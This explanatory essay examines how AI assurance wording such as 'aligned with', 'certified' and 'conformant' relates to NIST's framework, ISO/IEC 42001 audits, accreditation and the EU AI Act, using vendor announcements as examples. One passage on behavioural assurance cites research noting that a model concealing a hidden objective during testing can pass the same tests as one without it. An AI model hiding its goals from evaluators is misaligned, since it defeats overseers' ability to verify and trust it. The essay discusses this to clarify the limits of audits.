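# How the wording of AI assurance claims shapes what buyers and regulators believe

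## What an AI assurance claim says

An AI assurance claim is a public statement meant to give people confidence that an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets some standard. Companies make these claims on product pages, in blog posts and in the paperwork they send to buyers, using a small set of words: aligned, conformant, certified, assessed, audited, committed. Buyers and regulators rely on these words because few of them can examine an AI system themselves. But the words stand for very different amounts of checking, and readers often infer more checking than took place. Researchers have run few experiments on how people read such wording about AI, so much of the evidence comes from financial audit, sustainability reporting, medicine and advertising, where similar words have been used for longer.

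*What is responsible AI?*, an undated web page from the networking equipment maker Cisco, contains a typical claim: "Cisco's Responsible AI Framework aligns to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework." NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and its framework is voluntary guidance on managing the risks of AI. Most buyers would probably read the sentence without examining each part, though they would have to do so to work out what it supports.

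### The six parts of a claim

A full claim has a speaker, an object, a criterion, a method, a conclusion and a date. The object is the thing the claim is about, which may be a model, a product or a process inside a company. The criterion is the standard, law, framework or policy used to judge the object. The method is how the evidence was gathered.

In the example, Cisco is the speaker. The object is Cisco's own Responsible AI Framework, a set of internal rules, so the claim does not cover any particular model or product. The criterion is NIST's framework, although Cisco does not say whether it means all or part of it. The conclusion is that Cisco's framework "aligns to" NIST's. Cisco gives no method or date.

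The 2024 version of Cisco's published framework is two pages long and has five headings: guidance and oversight, controls, incident management, industry leadership, and external engagement. The text does not mention NIST, and it has no table matching Cisco's practices to NIST's recommendations. Cisco may well keep such a table in its files, but a buyer who has only these documents cannot know.

Accountants have long used a similar list. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) says every assurance engagement needs five elements: three separate parties, a subject that can be examined, suitable criteria to judge it by, enough evidence of the right kind, and a written report. The three parties are the practitioner who checks the information, the responsible party who answers for it, and the users who will rely on the result. Cisco's sentence has a responsible party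 and users but no practitioner. ICAEW's *The five elements* describes suitable criteria as relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, so that people who apply them get reasonably consistent results. Accountants also grade their conclusions as reasonable assurance (a high level of confidence) or limited assurance (a lower level).

An assurance claim should state the date separately because AI systems change often. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, describes existing assessments as one-off snapshots and notes that companies frequently update their systems without letting outsiders reassess the risks. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, includes this limit in the conclusion, so that evidence supports a claim only for the versions, time window and conditions that the evaluators specified.

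*R-BED* also uses arithmetic to show why the method matters. If no failures occur, evaluators need 29 trials to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than one in ten, because a system that fails one time in ten has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing 29 independent trials in a row. They need 2,995 trials to be equally confident that the rate is no higher than one in a thousand, but a vendor could write "no failures in testing" after either set of trials.

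Omissions like Cisco's are common. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that system cards, the documents AI companies publish alongside new models, often omit details of methods and sometimes don't name outside evaluators. More than half of the documents covered by *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing integrated AI systems, specify no explicit role for an auditor. Cisco's page makes an assurance claim but doesn't present an assurance case, which *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that the claim is true.

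### Who does the checking

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), an international vocabulary usually cited as ISO/IEC 17000, defines the terms for different kinds of checker. Its general term, conformity assessment, covers any activity that demonstrates whether something meets stated requirements. First-party checking is done by the organisation that provides the thing being checked, or that is itself being checked. Second-party checking is done by someone with a user's interest, such as a purchaser or a consumer group. Third-party checking is done by a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. An outside consultant who carries out an internal audit on a company's behalf, and under its control, is still doing first-party work.

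Attestation is a formal statement, issued after a review and a decision, that someone has demonstrated that the object meets its requirements. An attestation issued by the provider is called a declaration. Certification is third-party attestation about a product, process, person or management system. Accreditation is third-party attestation that a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in its work.

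Every attestation has a scope, and a certificate or report should include a scope statement listing the products, sites, activities and dates it covers. Keeping an attestation valid over time takes repeated checks, which the ISO/IEC vocabulary calls surveillance. A valid attestation does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee. ISO/IEC chose not to define "conformity" or address "compliance" in the vocabulary, though both are among the most common words in vendors' claims.

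Cisco's sentence is first-party at best under these definitions. It counts as a declaration only if someone at Cisco reviewed the framework against NIST's and reached a decision, and Cisco does not say whether anyone did. In Cisco's *Responsible AI is built on a foundation of privacy*, the company's chief legal officer repeats the sentence and then describes assessments by Cisco's trained assessors. These assessors examine AI products and tools from outside suppliers and judge them by Cisco's own principles. Nobody in that account compares the framework with NIST's, so the assessments are not evidence of alignment, though a quick reader might take them as such.

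Independent assessment helps, though *R-BED* notes that independence does not make evidence correct. *R-BED* grades independence from I0, where the team that builds or runs the system assesses itself, to I3, where an external party has no commercial dependence on the outcome. Many outside evaluators of AI fall between these levels. As of December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, they relied on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

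### The expectation gap

Financial auditors have argued for decades about the difference between what they do and what the public thinks they do. *Audit expectation gap*, a literature review, traces the term "expectation gap" to Liggio, who in 1974 described a difference between the performance envisaged by accountants and that envisaged by users of financial statements. For assurance in general, the expectation gap is the difference between what readers believe an engagement establishes and what it actually establishes.

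The most influential account of the gap's make-up is Porter's, from 1993. Porter compared what society expects of auditors with how society thinks they perform, and split the difference into three components, which *Impact of Audit Education on Perceptions of Deficient Auditor Performance* sets out:

- Unreasonable expectations: society expects duties that auditors could not reasonably perform.
- Deficient standards: society expects duties that are reasonable, but no law or professional standard imposes them.
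- Deficient performance: the duties exist, and society thinks auditors perform them badly.

*The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020) reports that deficient standards made up half of the expectation gap that Porter measured in New Zealand, so ignorant readers were far from the whole problem.

The scheme also applies fairly easily to AI. A buyer who expects a certificate to guarantee that a chatbot will never give harmful advice wants something that no checker can deliver. It is reasonable to expect an auditor to retest a system after a major update, and if no rule requires this, the standards are at fault. If a rule requires it and buyers think the auditor skipped it, their complaint is about the auditor's performance.

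What counts as reasonable is less settled for AI than for accounts. Porter's test was whether a duty would bring more benefit than cost, but for some AI claims the necessary checks may not be possible at all. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, discuss the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. Testers who observe only the model's outputs cannot establish this, because a model that conceals an objective during testing can produce the same test results as a model that never had one. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile when an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or when the structure of the evidence does not support the step from evidence to claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They think testing is often adequate for narrower matters, such as bounds on demographic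 bias.

Seth and Sankarapu relate their "audit gap" to an older gap described in accounting. Theirs is the difference between the access to AI systems that laws presume and the access that independent verifiers can get. Unlike the accounting gap, it does not depend on what readers believe, so either gap can change without the other, and a perfectly informed buyer would still face the audit gap.

The word "expectation" is also ambiguous. Dennis (2010), in *What Do You Expect?*, argues that writers on the audit gap use it to mean either a belief about what auditors do or a desire that they should do it. He illustrates this with Nelson's signal before the Battle of Trafalgar. Nelson first wanted to say that England "confides" that every man will do his duty, meaning that it was confident he would. The signal book had a single symbol for "expects", but "confides" had to be spelled out letter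 by letter, so the fleet got "expects", which added a suggestion of hope or demand to a statement of confidence.

According to Dennis, the remedy depends on whether people misunderstand auditors' duties or disagree with them. Someone who wrongly believes that auditors have a duty to detect all fraud can be corrected, but someone who knows they have no such duty and thinks they should has no misunderstanding to correct. That person disagrees with the legislators and standard setters who decide what auditors must do, and the two sides need to argue about what audits are for. Dennis suspects that it has suited the auditing profession to treat such demands as misunderstandings.

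People have both kinds of expectation about AI assurance. Better wording could correct a buyer's false belief that "certified" means somebody tested the model. But participants in Thinks Strategy and Insight's *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, research published by the UK government, wanted an independent body with technical expertise to do the assuring, and would not trust assurance from a developer alone. A vendor could describe its self-assessment honestly and still leave them dissatisfied.

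### Two recurring errors

Readers of AI assurance claims are prone to two errors, whichever word the vendor chooses. One is to mistake a claim about one thing for a claim about another. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls the auditor's version of this mistake an "abstraction error", which means treating a finding about a part as if it applied to the whole. The paper gives four ways this can happen. Auditors may examine a company's flagship product but not a riskier internal model. They may test a configuration that the company later changes, for example by adding a tool or loosening a filter. They may find each component safe when the assembled system is not. Or they may confirm that the public interface is secure when the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, are less well protected. In each case the original finding can be correct, but it does not support the broader conclusion.

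Vendors themselves can overstate what a certification covers. *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) describes three different things as certified: the company's commitment in the headline, its AI management system (the policies and processes it uses to run its AI work) in the text, and "our certified AI services" a few paragraphs later. Only the second description is accurate, because the standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for management systems. Microsoft likewise announced that its Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot had achieved certification to ISO/IEC 42001, which could easily lead readers to conclude that a certifier had tested the models.

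The other error is to read an intention, or a company's judgement of itself, as a finding. To make a finding, someone must gather evidence and compare it with a criterion. A commitment is about future conduct, so there is nothing yet to compare. The two can be confused even when outsiders have done real work, as happened at Workday, which sells business software. It hired one firm, Coalfire, to evaluate its AI processes against NIST's framework and another, Schellman, to certify its governance programme to ISO/IEC 42001. The firms looked at processes, but Workday drew a conclusion about its own intentions, telling readers that the evaluations "validate our commitment to the highest standards of responsible AI".

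Self-assessment is a subtler case, since the company may have gathered plenty of evidence. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), says that self-assessments are important and often a starting point for independent evaluations, but differ in value from them. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) says that companies should be responsible for proving that their systems perform as claimed, throughout the life of the system. A self-assessment that outsiders cannot see does little to meet that responsibility.

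### The opening sentence, filled in twice

If an imaginary vendor published Cisco's sentence to describe its own framework and a buyer asked for the missing parts, the vendor's answers could look like either column below.

| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The vendor's marketing staff | The vendor, citing an outside firm's signed report |
| Object | A two-page policy document | The company's AI governance programme, as applied to three named products |
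| Criterion | The general themes of NIST's framework | A named edition of NIST's framework, with any excluded parts listed |
| Method | An employee read the two documents side by side | The firm read records, interviewed staff and sampled product files |
| Conclusion | The two cover similar ground | The programme met every recommendation except four, which the report names |
| Date | None | Evidence from January to June 2026, with a new check due after a year or any major change |

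The vendor could print the same sentence above either column, and few readers would call it false. In the weak case, a buyer can reasonably believe that the company knows NIST's framework and has a roughly similar policy. In the strong case, the buyer can also believe that the programme ran largely as NIST recommends, for three products, over six months. Even the strong claim is about how the company governs its AI, so a buyer who wants to know how often a model gives dangerous answers needs a claim about the model's behaviour. Workday's announcement falls between the columns because the company names the outside firms, the object and the criteria, but gives no period, exclusions or detailed findings.

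## "Aligned with" a framework

A company can neither pass nor fail the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the criterion in Cisco's claim. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) presents it as voluntary guidance that organisations can apply "in varying degrees and capacities". It has four functions. Govern covers a company's policies, roles and culture. Map covers where people will use an AI system and the harm it could do there. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and manage covers what the company does about the risks it has found.

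NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, and each subcategory describes an outcome to pursue. Under Govern 1.6, for example, a company has ways to keep an inventory of its AI systems. Under Measure 2.11, it has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results, but there is no limit on how much bias is acceptable. Manage 1.3 calls for a response to high-priority risks, and accepting a risk is a permitted response. A company could therefore find serious bias in a product, document it, decide to accept it, and still achieve the outcomes in Measure 2.11 and Manage 1.3.

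Measure 2.6 is the nearest thing to a pass mark. Under it, a company demonstrates that a system is safe and that its remaining risk does not exceed the company's risk tolerance. NIST does not prescribe a tolerance, so where no law or industry guideline supplies one, the company sets its own. Two vendors could therefore sell the same chatbot, and only the more cautious vendor would fail to meet the measure.

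There is no official certificate either. Modulos, which sells AI governance software, tells customers that NIST does not certify organisations or products against the framework. IS Partners' *NIST AI RMF*, a page from a commercial assessor, says the same and suggests self-assessment as one way to show adherence. NIST itself has addressed the question for its Cybersecurity Framework, which is separate but has a similar design. NIST's *Transitioning from CSF v1.1 to CSF v2.0* rules out certifications and endorsements, and reports no plans for a conformity assessment programme. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework FAQs Using The Framework*, last updated in 2016, encouraged the private sector to develop its own programmes. Private firms now offer something similar for AI.

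### Four phrases for a loose relationship

Vendors have several ways to describe how their practices relate to a framework like this. In ordinary English, "informed by" means only that someone read the framework and took something from it. "Based on" means that the company's policy grew out of the framework, although the company may have dropped or rewritten parts of it. "Consistent with" means that the two do not conflict, so even a policy that never mentions testing is consistent with advice to test. "Aligned with" suggests that the two correspond, but leaves open how closely and on how many points.

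Vendors do not reliably observe these differences. The RAI Institute, which runs a certification programme for responsible AI, writes on an undated page that the programme "aligns with and incorporates the concepts and approach" of NIST's framework. In the same sentence, the institute says it looked to international principles, laws and emerging norms to inform its scheme, so "aligns with" here seems to mean something close to "informed by". NIST was also relaxed about wording when asked how "using", "adopting" and "implementing" its Cybersecurity Framework differ, replying that the words are "fairly interchangeable". A buyer can't learn much from "aligned with" alone and has to find out what the company did.

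### From practices to a claim

A company that takes the work seriously starts by choosing which subcategories to apply. NIST expects some organisations to apply a selection and others to apply all of them, and says the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist". The company may record its choice in a target profile, which describes the outcomes it wants, and compare this with a current profile, which describes what it achieves now. NIST prescribes no template for either, so a target profile can be long or short.

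Staff then map the company's practices to the chosen subcategories by writing beside each one the policy, process or record that they think satisfies it. For the inventory in Govern 1.6, they might enter the IT department's register of AI systems.

The hardest part is deciding what counts as a match. One company may be satisfied that the register exists, while a stricter one may pick ten products and check that all ten are in it. NIST asks for "mechanisms" that are "in place" and have resources in line with the company's priorities, which leaves the company to decide how well they must work. NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggested actions for each subcategory, but companies may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like.

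Two imaginary companies show how far apart the results can be. Each has counted the subcategories for which it found a match.

| Function | Subcategories | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Map | 18 | 5 | 17 |
| Measure | 22 | 0 | 20 |
| Manage | 13 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 72 | 24 (33%) | 68 (94%) |

Both companies can write "our AI governance programme is aligned with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework". Company A has used the framework properly, starting with govern and moving on to map, which is the order NIST expects most users to follow. If its target profile contains only those 24 outcomes, it can also report that it has met its target in full. But none of the 24 outcomes is in the measure function, so the claim gives a buyer no reason to think Company A has tested anything.

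The totals also depend on the matching rule. Suppose half of Company A's matches are written policies with no sign that anyone follows them. A reviewer who insisted on records would cut its total from 24 to 12, or one outcome in six, and Company A could still publish the same sentence. A high total can also mislead, because one of the four outcomes Company B missed could be Measure 2.6, which covers safety. To judge either company, a buyer needs the list of outcomes and the matching rule as well as the percentage.

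The buyer also needs to know which version of the framework the claim refers to. According to NIST's main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, version 1.0 is being revised. Once a new version appears, a claim without a version number or date could refer to either one.

### Crosswalks between frameworks

Many companies already organise their work around another standard. They can compare it with NIST's framework using a crosswalk, a table that pairs items in one framework with items on similar subjects in another. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, can look up the related NIST subcategories and might then claim alignment with NIST's framework without examining its own practices again.

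NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists about a dozen of these tables, some written by NIST and others by outside organisations. NIST warns there that listing a crosswalk does not mean NIST endorses the other document, or that either document covers everything in the other. The list credits the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk to Microsoft, although people often call it NIST's.

The crosswalk on NIST's site has at least one ISO/IEC entry for each of the 72 subcategories, which makes its coverage look complete. But none of its 281 references points to Annex A, which lists the standard's controls. Of these references, 79 point to the main clauses and 202 to Annex B, which contains guidance on putting the controls into practice. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) drew attention to this gap, and its counts match the document. Tesseract Academy sells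 audits of AI assurance claims, so it has an interest in finding faults, and the gap is less serious than the title suggests. As Tesseract Academy acknowledges, the numbering of Annex B corresponds to that of Annex A, so a reader can usually work out which control a reference belongs to.

The crosswalk also covers the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, not the published edition, and it contains slips. For instance, item B.2.2 is titled "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another. Even a flawless crosswalk would only match topics. For example, the outcome in NIST's Measure 2.6 is that the company has demonstrated that its system is safe. The crosswalk pairs it with four ISO/IEC items, on event logs, operation and monitoring, verification and validation, and risk assessment. A company could do all four diligently and learn from them that its system is dangerous, in which case it would have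 done the ISO/IEC work without achieving NIST's outcome.

The comparison can be much coarser than this. INCITS's *Crosswalk NIST AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2025), from a US standards committee, matches whole functions of the NIST framework to a guidance standard on AI risk. Its single row for the govern function matches 19 subcategories to a group of passages on subjects such as leadership, design and evaluation. A company could have something in place that fits that row while neglecting most of the 19 subcategories.

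Software vendors also publish crosswalks to their own products. Data443's *Mapping AI Controls to NIST AI RMF and ISO 42001*, an undated post, pairs both frameworks with features of its product Vaikora and offers the full table as a spreadsheet that customers can add to "evidence packages". On another page, Data443 describes a healthcare vendor that maps Vaikora's preset rules to NIST's manage function, "providing direct evidence of incident response capability". The mapping is evidence that the software has features meant for handling incidents. The healthcare vendor would need records of a real incident or a drill to show that it can handle one.

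### When an outside firm attests to alignment

Some vendors pay an outside firm to compare their practices with the framework. On 12 June 2025, Workday (2025) announced that it had received "independent attestation of alignment" with NIST's framework from the firm Coalfire, alongside its ISO/IEC 42001 result.

"Attestation of alignment" is a careful phrase, but the announcement also calls the two results "third party accreditations" and, in the next sentence, "certifications". "Accreditations" is wrong under the ISO/IEC vocabulary because Workday does not certify others. "Certifications" is arguable, but readers could easily take it to mean NIST runs an official scheme.

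Dayforce (2026), a rival maker of workplace software, announced on 10 February 2026 that it had "attained NIST AI RMF attestation". Without the word "alignment", the phrase sounds even more like something NIST issues, but according to Modulos no such attestation exists. Dayforce's blog post *Trustworthy AI* (2026), published the same day, used "aligning" for both ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework, although the company holds a certificate only for ISO/IEC 42001.

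An outside attestation does show a buyer that somebody made the comparison, which Cisco's sentence does not. The outside firm also has a reputation to protect, which gives it some reason to reject generous matches even though its client is paying.

However, the attestation cannot supply the missing pass mark. An attestation needs specified requirements, but NIST's framework offers a choice of outcomes, so the outside firm and its client have to decide which subcategories to include and what counts as a match. On its own, the framework would probably fail ICAEW's test for suitable criteria, because two competent firms could choose different subcategories and disagree about the same company. A buyer who sees "independent attestation" should ask for the report and look for the subcategories tested, the matching rule, the products covered and the dates.

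Vendors can also claim more than an attestation could support. In a blog post about its two results, Workday wrote that the NIST attestation "validates our leading risk-based approach to AI governance". Coalfire's evaluation could show that Workday takes a risk-based approach, but not that the approach is a leading one, because NIST's framework provides no way to rank companies.

### The case for the phrase

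"Aligned with" is defensible because the stronger words would be worse. "Certified" would suggest an official scheme that does not exist, and "compliant" would suggest requirements that NIST did not write. A company that has used the framework needs some way to say so, and a modest phrase suits voluntary guidance.

The phrase also suits small firms. NIST designed the framework to be flexible enough for organisations of all sizes, and a firm with a dozen employees may not have the staff to pursue all 72 outcomes. If only companies that had achieved nearly all of them could mention the framework, a small firm that had achieved 24 of them well would have nothing to report and less reason to begin. Those 24 might also protect customers better than the 68 achieved by a large company that relies mostly on written policies.

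These are good reasons to allow claims of partial alignment, but they don't justify leaving out how partial it is. When every company uses the same sentence, Company B gets no credit from buyers for achieving 44 more outcomes, and Company A has little commercial reason to go further. The incentive to claim alignment may also be growing. Data443 calls the framework "operationally near-mandatory for federal contractors", and Modulos tells customers that alignment supports a defence under a Texas AI law, HB 149. Data443 and Modulos sell products for this work, so they have reason to stress its importance, but customers who believe them will want to claim alignment as early as they can.

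Sustainability reporting already has fixed phrases that separate full from partial use of a standard. Even without such phrases, Company A could write: "As of June 2026, we have achieved all 19 govern outcomes and five of the 18 map outcomes in version 1.0 of NIST's framework. We have not started on measure or manage." This would take almost no extra work, since the company had to make that list before it could honestly claim alignment.

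## "Conformant", "compliant" and "certified"

Unlike NIST's framework, the management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001 has requirements that a company can fail to meet. Gierl (2026) explains in *ISO 42001* that clauses 4 to 10 are mandatory. One of them requires regular internal audits, so a company that never carries one out does not conform.

"Conformant" means that something meets the requirements of a standard, and a certifier can decide whether it does. "Compliant" is best kept for the law, because only a regulator or a court can decide whether a company has complied with a law. Until one of them does, a vendor's claim of compliance is its own legal opinion. A company can meet a standard and still break the law, or obey the law without following any standard. The certifier BSI tells customers that ISO/IEC 42001 "does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation".

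Few vendors or certifiers distinguish between these terms. Google Cloud's customer page *ISO/IEC 42001* describes three product lines as "certified as ISO/IEC 42001:2023 compliant". BSI's *AI management system certification* (2024) offers "independently certifying that you are aligned" to the standard, which combines "certifying", the strongest term in the field, with "aligned", one of the weakest.

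Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists four "compliance credentials" for its commercial products. Two are certificates to international standards, ISO 27001 for information security and ISO/IEC 42001 for AI management. The third is a pair of SOC 2 reports, which accountants write about a company's controls. Only the fourth, a "HIPAA-ready configuration", concerns a law, the US health privacy statute. "Ready" suggests that the customer still has work to do before its own use complies.

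### Declarations and certificates

A company can declare on its own that it conforms. This is usually called a supplier's declaration of conformity, and the international standard ISO/IEC 17050-1 (2004) lists what one should contain. The supplier gives its name and address, identifies the object of the declaration, lists the standards that object meets, notes any limits, and dates and signs the document. These items cover most of the six parts of a claim. The method is missing and belongs in a separate file of supporting evidence.

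A signed declaration has some value because it makes a named party answerable for a specific statement. Manufacturers sell many ordinary goods in Europe on this basis. But an unsigned line on a product page, such as "our AI governance conforms to ISO/IEC 42001", has few of these features. A buyer who wants to rely on it should ask for the full declaration and the supporting file.

Certification adds an outside body that examines the evidence and can refuse to issue a certificate, so "self-certified" is a contradiction under the ISO/IEC vocabulary. "ISO-certified" is misleading because ISO and its partner IEC only publish the standard. CEPA, a think tank that works on European policy, points out that ISO does not inspect companies or award certificates, and that private certification bodies do the audits.

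### How a company earns an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Suppose a software firm sells a customer-service chatbot and a tool that ranks job applicants. It also uses AI internally to forecast sales. A large customer asks the firm for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

The firm first decides the scope, which could include all three systems or only the one the customer buys. Schellman, which certified Workday, finds that organisations generally build their scope around customer-facing services, because it is usually customers who ask for certification. According to Gierl, the firm must also determine its role for each system in scope. It might have built the ranking tool itself but bought the chatbot's model from a laboratory, and those roles bring different responsibilities.

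Next, the firm assesses its risks and chooses controls, such as a procedure for checking training data or a channel for reporting problems. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls. The firm writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and explains why it included or excluded each control. Google Cloud tells customers that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Two certified firms can therefore use different controls, and a buyer needs the statement of applicability to know which ones.

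The certification body then audits in two stages, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Stage 1 covers the management system's documents and design, and stage 2 covers how well it works in operation. For the ranking tool, a stage 1 auditor might read the firm's procedure for assessing bias. At stage 2, the auditor might ask for the last release's bias assessment, find out who approved it, and check that the firm followed its procedure. *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System*, a page by the certifier ERM CVS, also lists human impacts and the match between the management system and the AI systems in use as part of stage 2. So the auditors do look at the ranking tool, but mainly to see whether the firm manages it properly. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum level of bias for them to apply to the tool's results.

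An auditor who finds a breach of the standard records a nonconformity. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, the firm must correct a major nonconformity before it can be certified. For a minor one, it needs only a plan to fix it that the certifier accepts. A newly certified firm may therefore still have known minor faults.

The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns each year for a surveillance audit, which doesn't have to cover the whole management system. It does a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. The firm may update its chatbot many times between audits.

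Companies sometimes describe a yearly surveillance audit as a recertification. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, has been "recertified" for the second consecutive year, and quotes a Microsoft manager who calls recertification "the annual proof point of continuous improvement". Copilot was first certified in March 2025, so a three-year certificate would still have had two years to run. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* identifies the 2026 check as a surveillance audit. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, used that more exact term for its own one-year check. Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* reports that the auditors had no findings in November 2025.

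### Who checks the certifier

Anyone can set up a company and sell certificates, so buyers need a way to tell a competent certifier from a bad one. Accreditation, usually by a national body, is meant to provide it. For instance, CEPA reports that in January 2026 the UK's accreditation service accredited BSI, the first certifier under its scheme for ISO/IEC 42001.

NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form from India's accreditation board, shows part of this examination. For each clause of the rules, the certifier names the document in which it addresses that clause. The board's assessors then mark each clause yes or no and add comments. This is a paperwork check much like stage 1 of the client's own audit, except that it covers the certifier's documents.

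The rules come from ISO/IEC 17021-1 and from ISO/IEC 42006, which was published in July 2025 and adds requirements specific to AI (ISO/IEC, 2025). Many of the requirements in ISO/IEC 42006 protect the certifier's independence. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if it calls the work an "inspection" or an "assessment", apparently to stop certifiers from avoiding the rule by renaming the work. A certifier may still teach public courses that give only generic information, and it may check whether a client is ready for the audit.

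Every auditor on the team must also be able to apply knowledge of AI, and the team as a whole must know all the controls in Annex A. The team must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. No auditor needs experience in every area of AI, so a certifier can put a specialist in image recognition on one team and a specialist in language models on another.

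Several well-known certificates are older than ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for auditing AI management systems. AWS announced its certification in November 2024, Google Cloud in December 2024, Anthropic in January 2025 and Microsoft, for Copilot, in March 2025. All four called their certification accredited or named an accredited certifier. "Accredited" in those announcements cannot refer to the published standard, though this doesn't mean the first audits were poor.

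A buyer can check accreditation fairly easily, because a serious announcement names both the certifier and the body that accredited it. Accreditation shows that the certifier was fit to do the audit, but it doesn't widen the certificate's scope.

### The certificate and the announcement

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management system rather than an AI product. According to CEPA, it does not guarantee that ChatGPT will always give accurate answers, that nobody can misuse Claude, or that Gemini is free from bias. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a body that wants to put a mark of conformity on an AI product has to follow separate standards for certifying products, although it can reuse evidence from the management-system certificate.

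Certificates can state their limits plainly. EY CertifyPoint (2026) certifies Google's quality management system to ISO 9001, an older, general quality standard. Its certificate disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization being certified", because the audit relied on samples. It also grants no immunity from legal obligations and no permission to label products. It covers only certain processes for enterprise customers, and separate extracts list the products and locations. Google's AI certificate is separate, but it also covers a management system. Few people who see "certified" on a web page would expect so many conditions.

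Of the large vendors, AWS describes its AI certificate most precisely. Patil names the four services that the original certification covered: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a page of answers for customers, says the certificate covers "the AWS AI management process over a specified scope of services". This wording presents the process as what is certified and the services as its scope. AWS also warns customers that using its services does not make them certified "by association".

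The title of Bell (2025), *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*, describes the product as certified. The article later gives a better description, saying that an outside auditor has validated how Microsoft applies a framework for managing risks. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists Copilot and Copilot Chat as the services in scope. Microsoft announced the certification of Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot separately, and Help Net Security reports that Copilot Studio has since been added to the Copilot certificate. "Microsoft is ISO 42001 certified" would therefore be too broad, and a buyer has to look up each product.

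Copilot also shows why nobody should read such a certificate as a finding about a model. Neowin's *Microsoft 365 Copilot clears AI security audit once again* reports that Copilot used only OpenAI's models in 2025 and has since added Anthropic's. The certificate stayed in force because it covers how Microsoft chooses, reviews and oversees whichever models it uses. A test result for the 2025 models would not have applied to the new ones. Even so, Neowin's headline calls this audit of AI management an "AI security audit".

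Anthropic (2025) announced "ISO 42001 certification for responsible AI" in its headline, and the text correctly stated that the certification was for "our AI management system". Anthropic named Schellman as the certifier and the ANSI National Accreditation Board as the accreditor, and told readers where to find the certificate, but did not say which products were in scope. It lists its credentials on a page about commercial products such as Claude for Work, and directs users of the consumer versions to a different page. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) describes the standard without naming any products. Someone who pays for Claude at home could not tell from the announcement whether the certificate covers the service they use.

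The announcement also lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the elements of the framework that Schellman had validated. Read carefully, this means that Anthropic has a process for such testing, but a hasty reader may think Schellman checked how Claude behaves.

Google went further when Manfra presented the certification to customers as another reason to believe that its AI services meet "industry standards for quality, safety, and ethical considerations". ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't set a level of quality or safety that a service must reach, so the certificate could support that claim only if "standards" means standards for managing AI. Most customers would think that the services themselves had passed an assessment. Google Cloud's customer page, by contrast, names the product lines covered (Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app)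 and links to a public database of certificates.

None of these companies appears to have invented a certificate, and all of them directed readers to more detail. But readers can easily conclude that a product is good because the process behind it is managed, and a headline like Microsoft's encourages this weak inference. A sound process does make a good product more likely, but how much more likely is an empirical question that can't be settled by auditing the process.

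### Conformity under the EU AI Act

The firm needs more than an ISO/IEC certificate to sell the applicant-ranking tool in the European Union. The EU's 2024 AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, and the provider of a high-risk system must show that the system meets legal requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act calls this process conformity assessment, so here "conformity" does mean meeting a law.

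Who carries out the assessment depends on the type of system.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
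| AI in products under older EU safety laws, such as lifts | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out these assessments. The maker of the ranking tool does not need one. It checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. By signing, the firm takes legal responsibility for the claim. On this product, the marking would mean that the maker had assessed its own work, so "CE-certified" would be wrong, even though the marking looks like a certifier's stamp.

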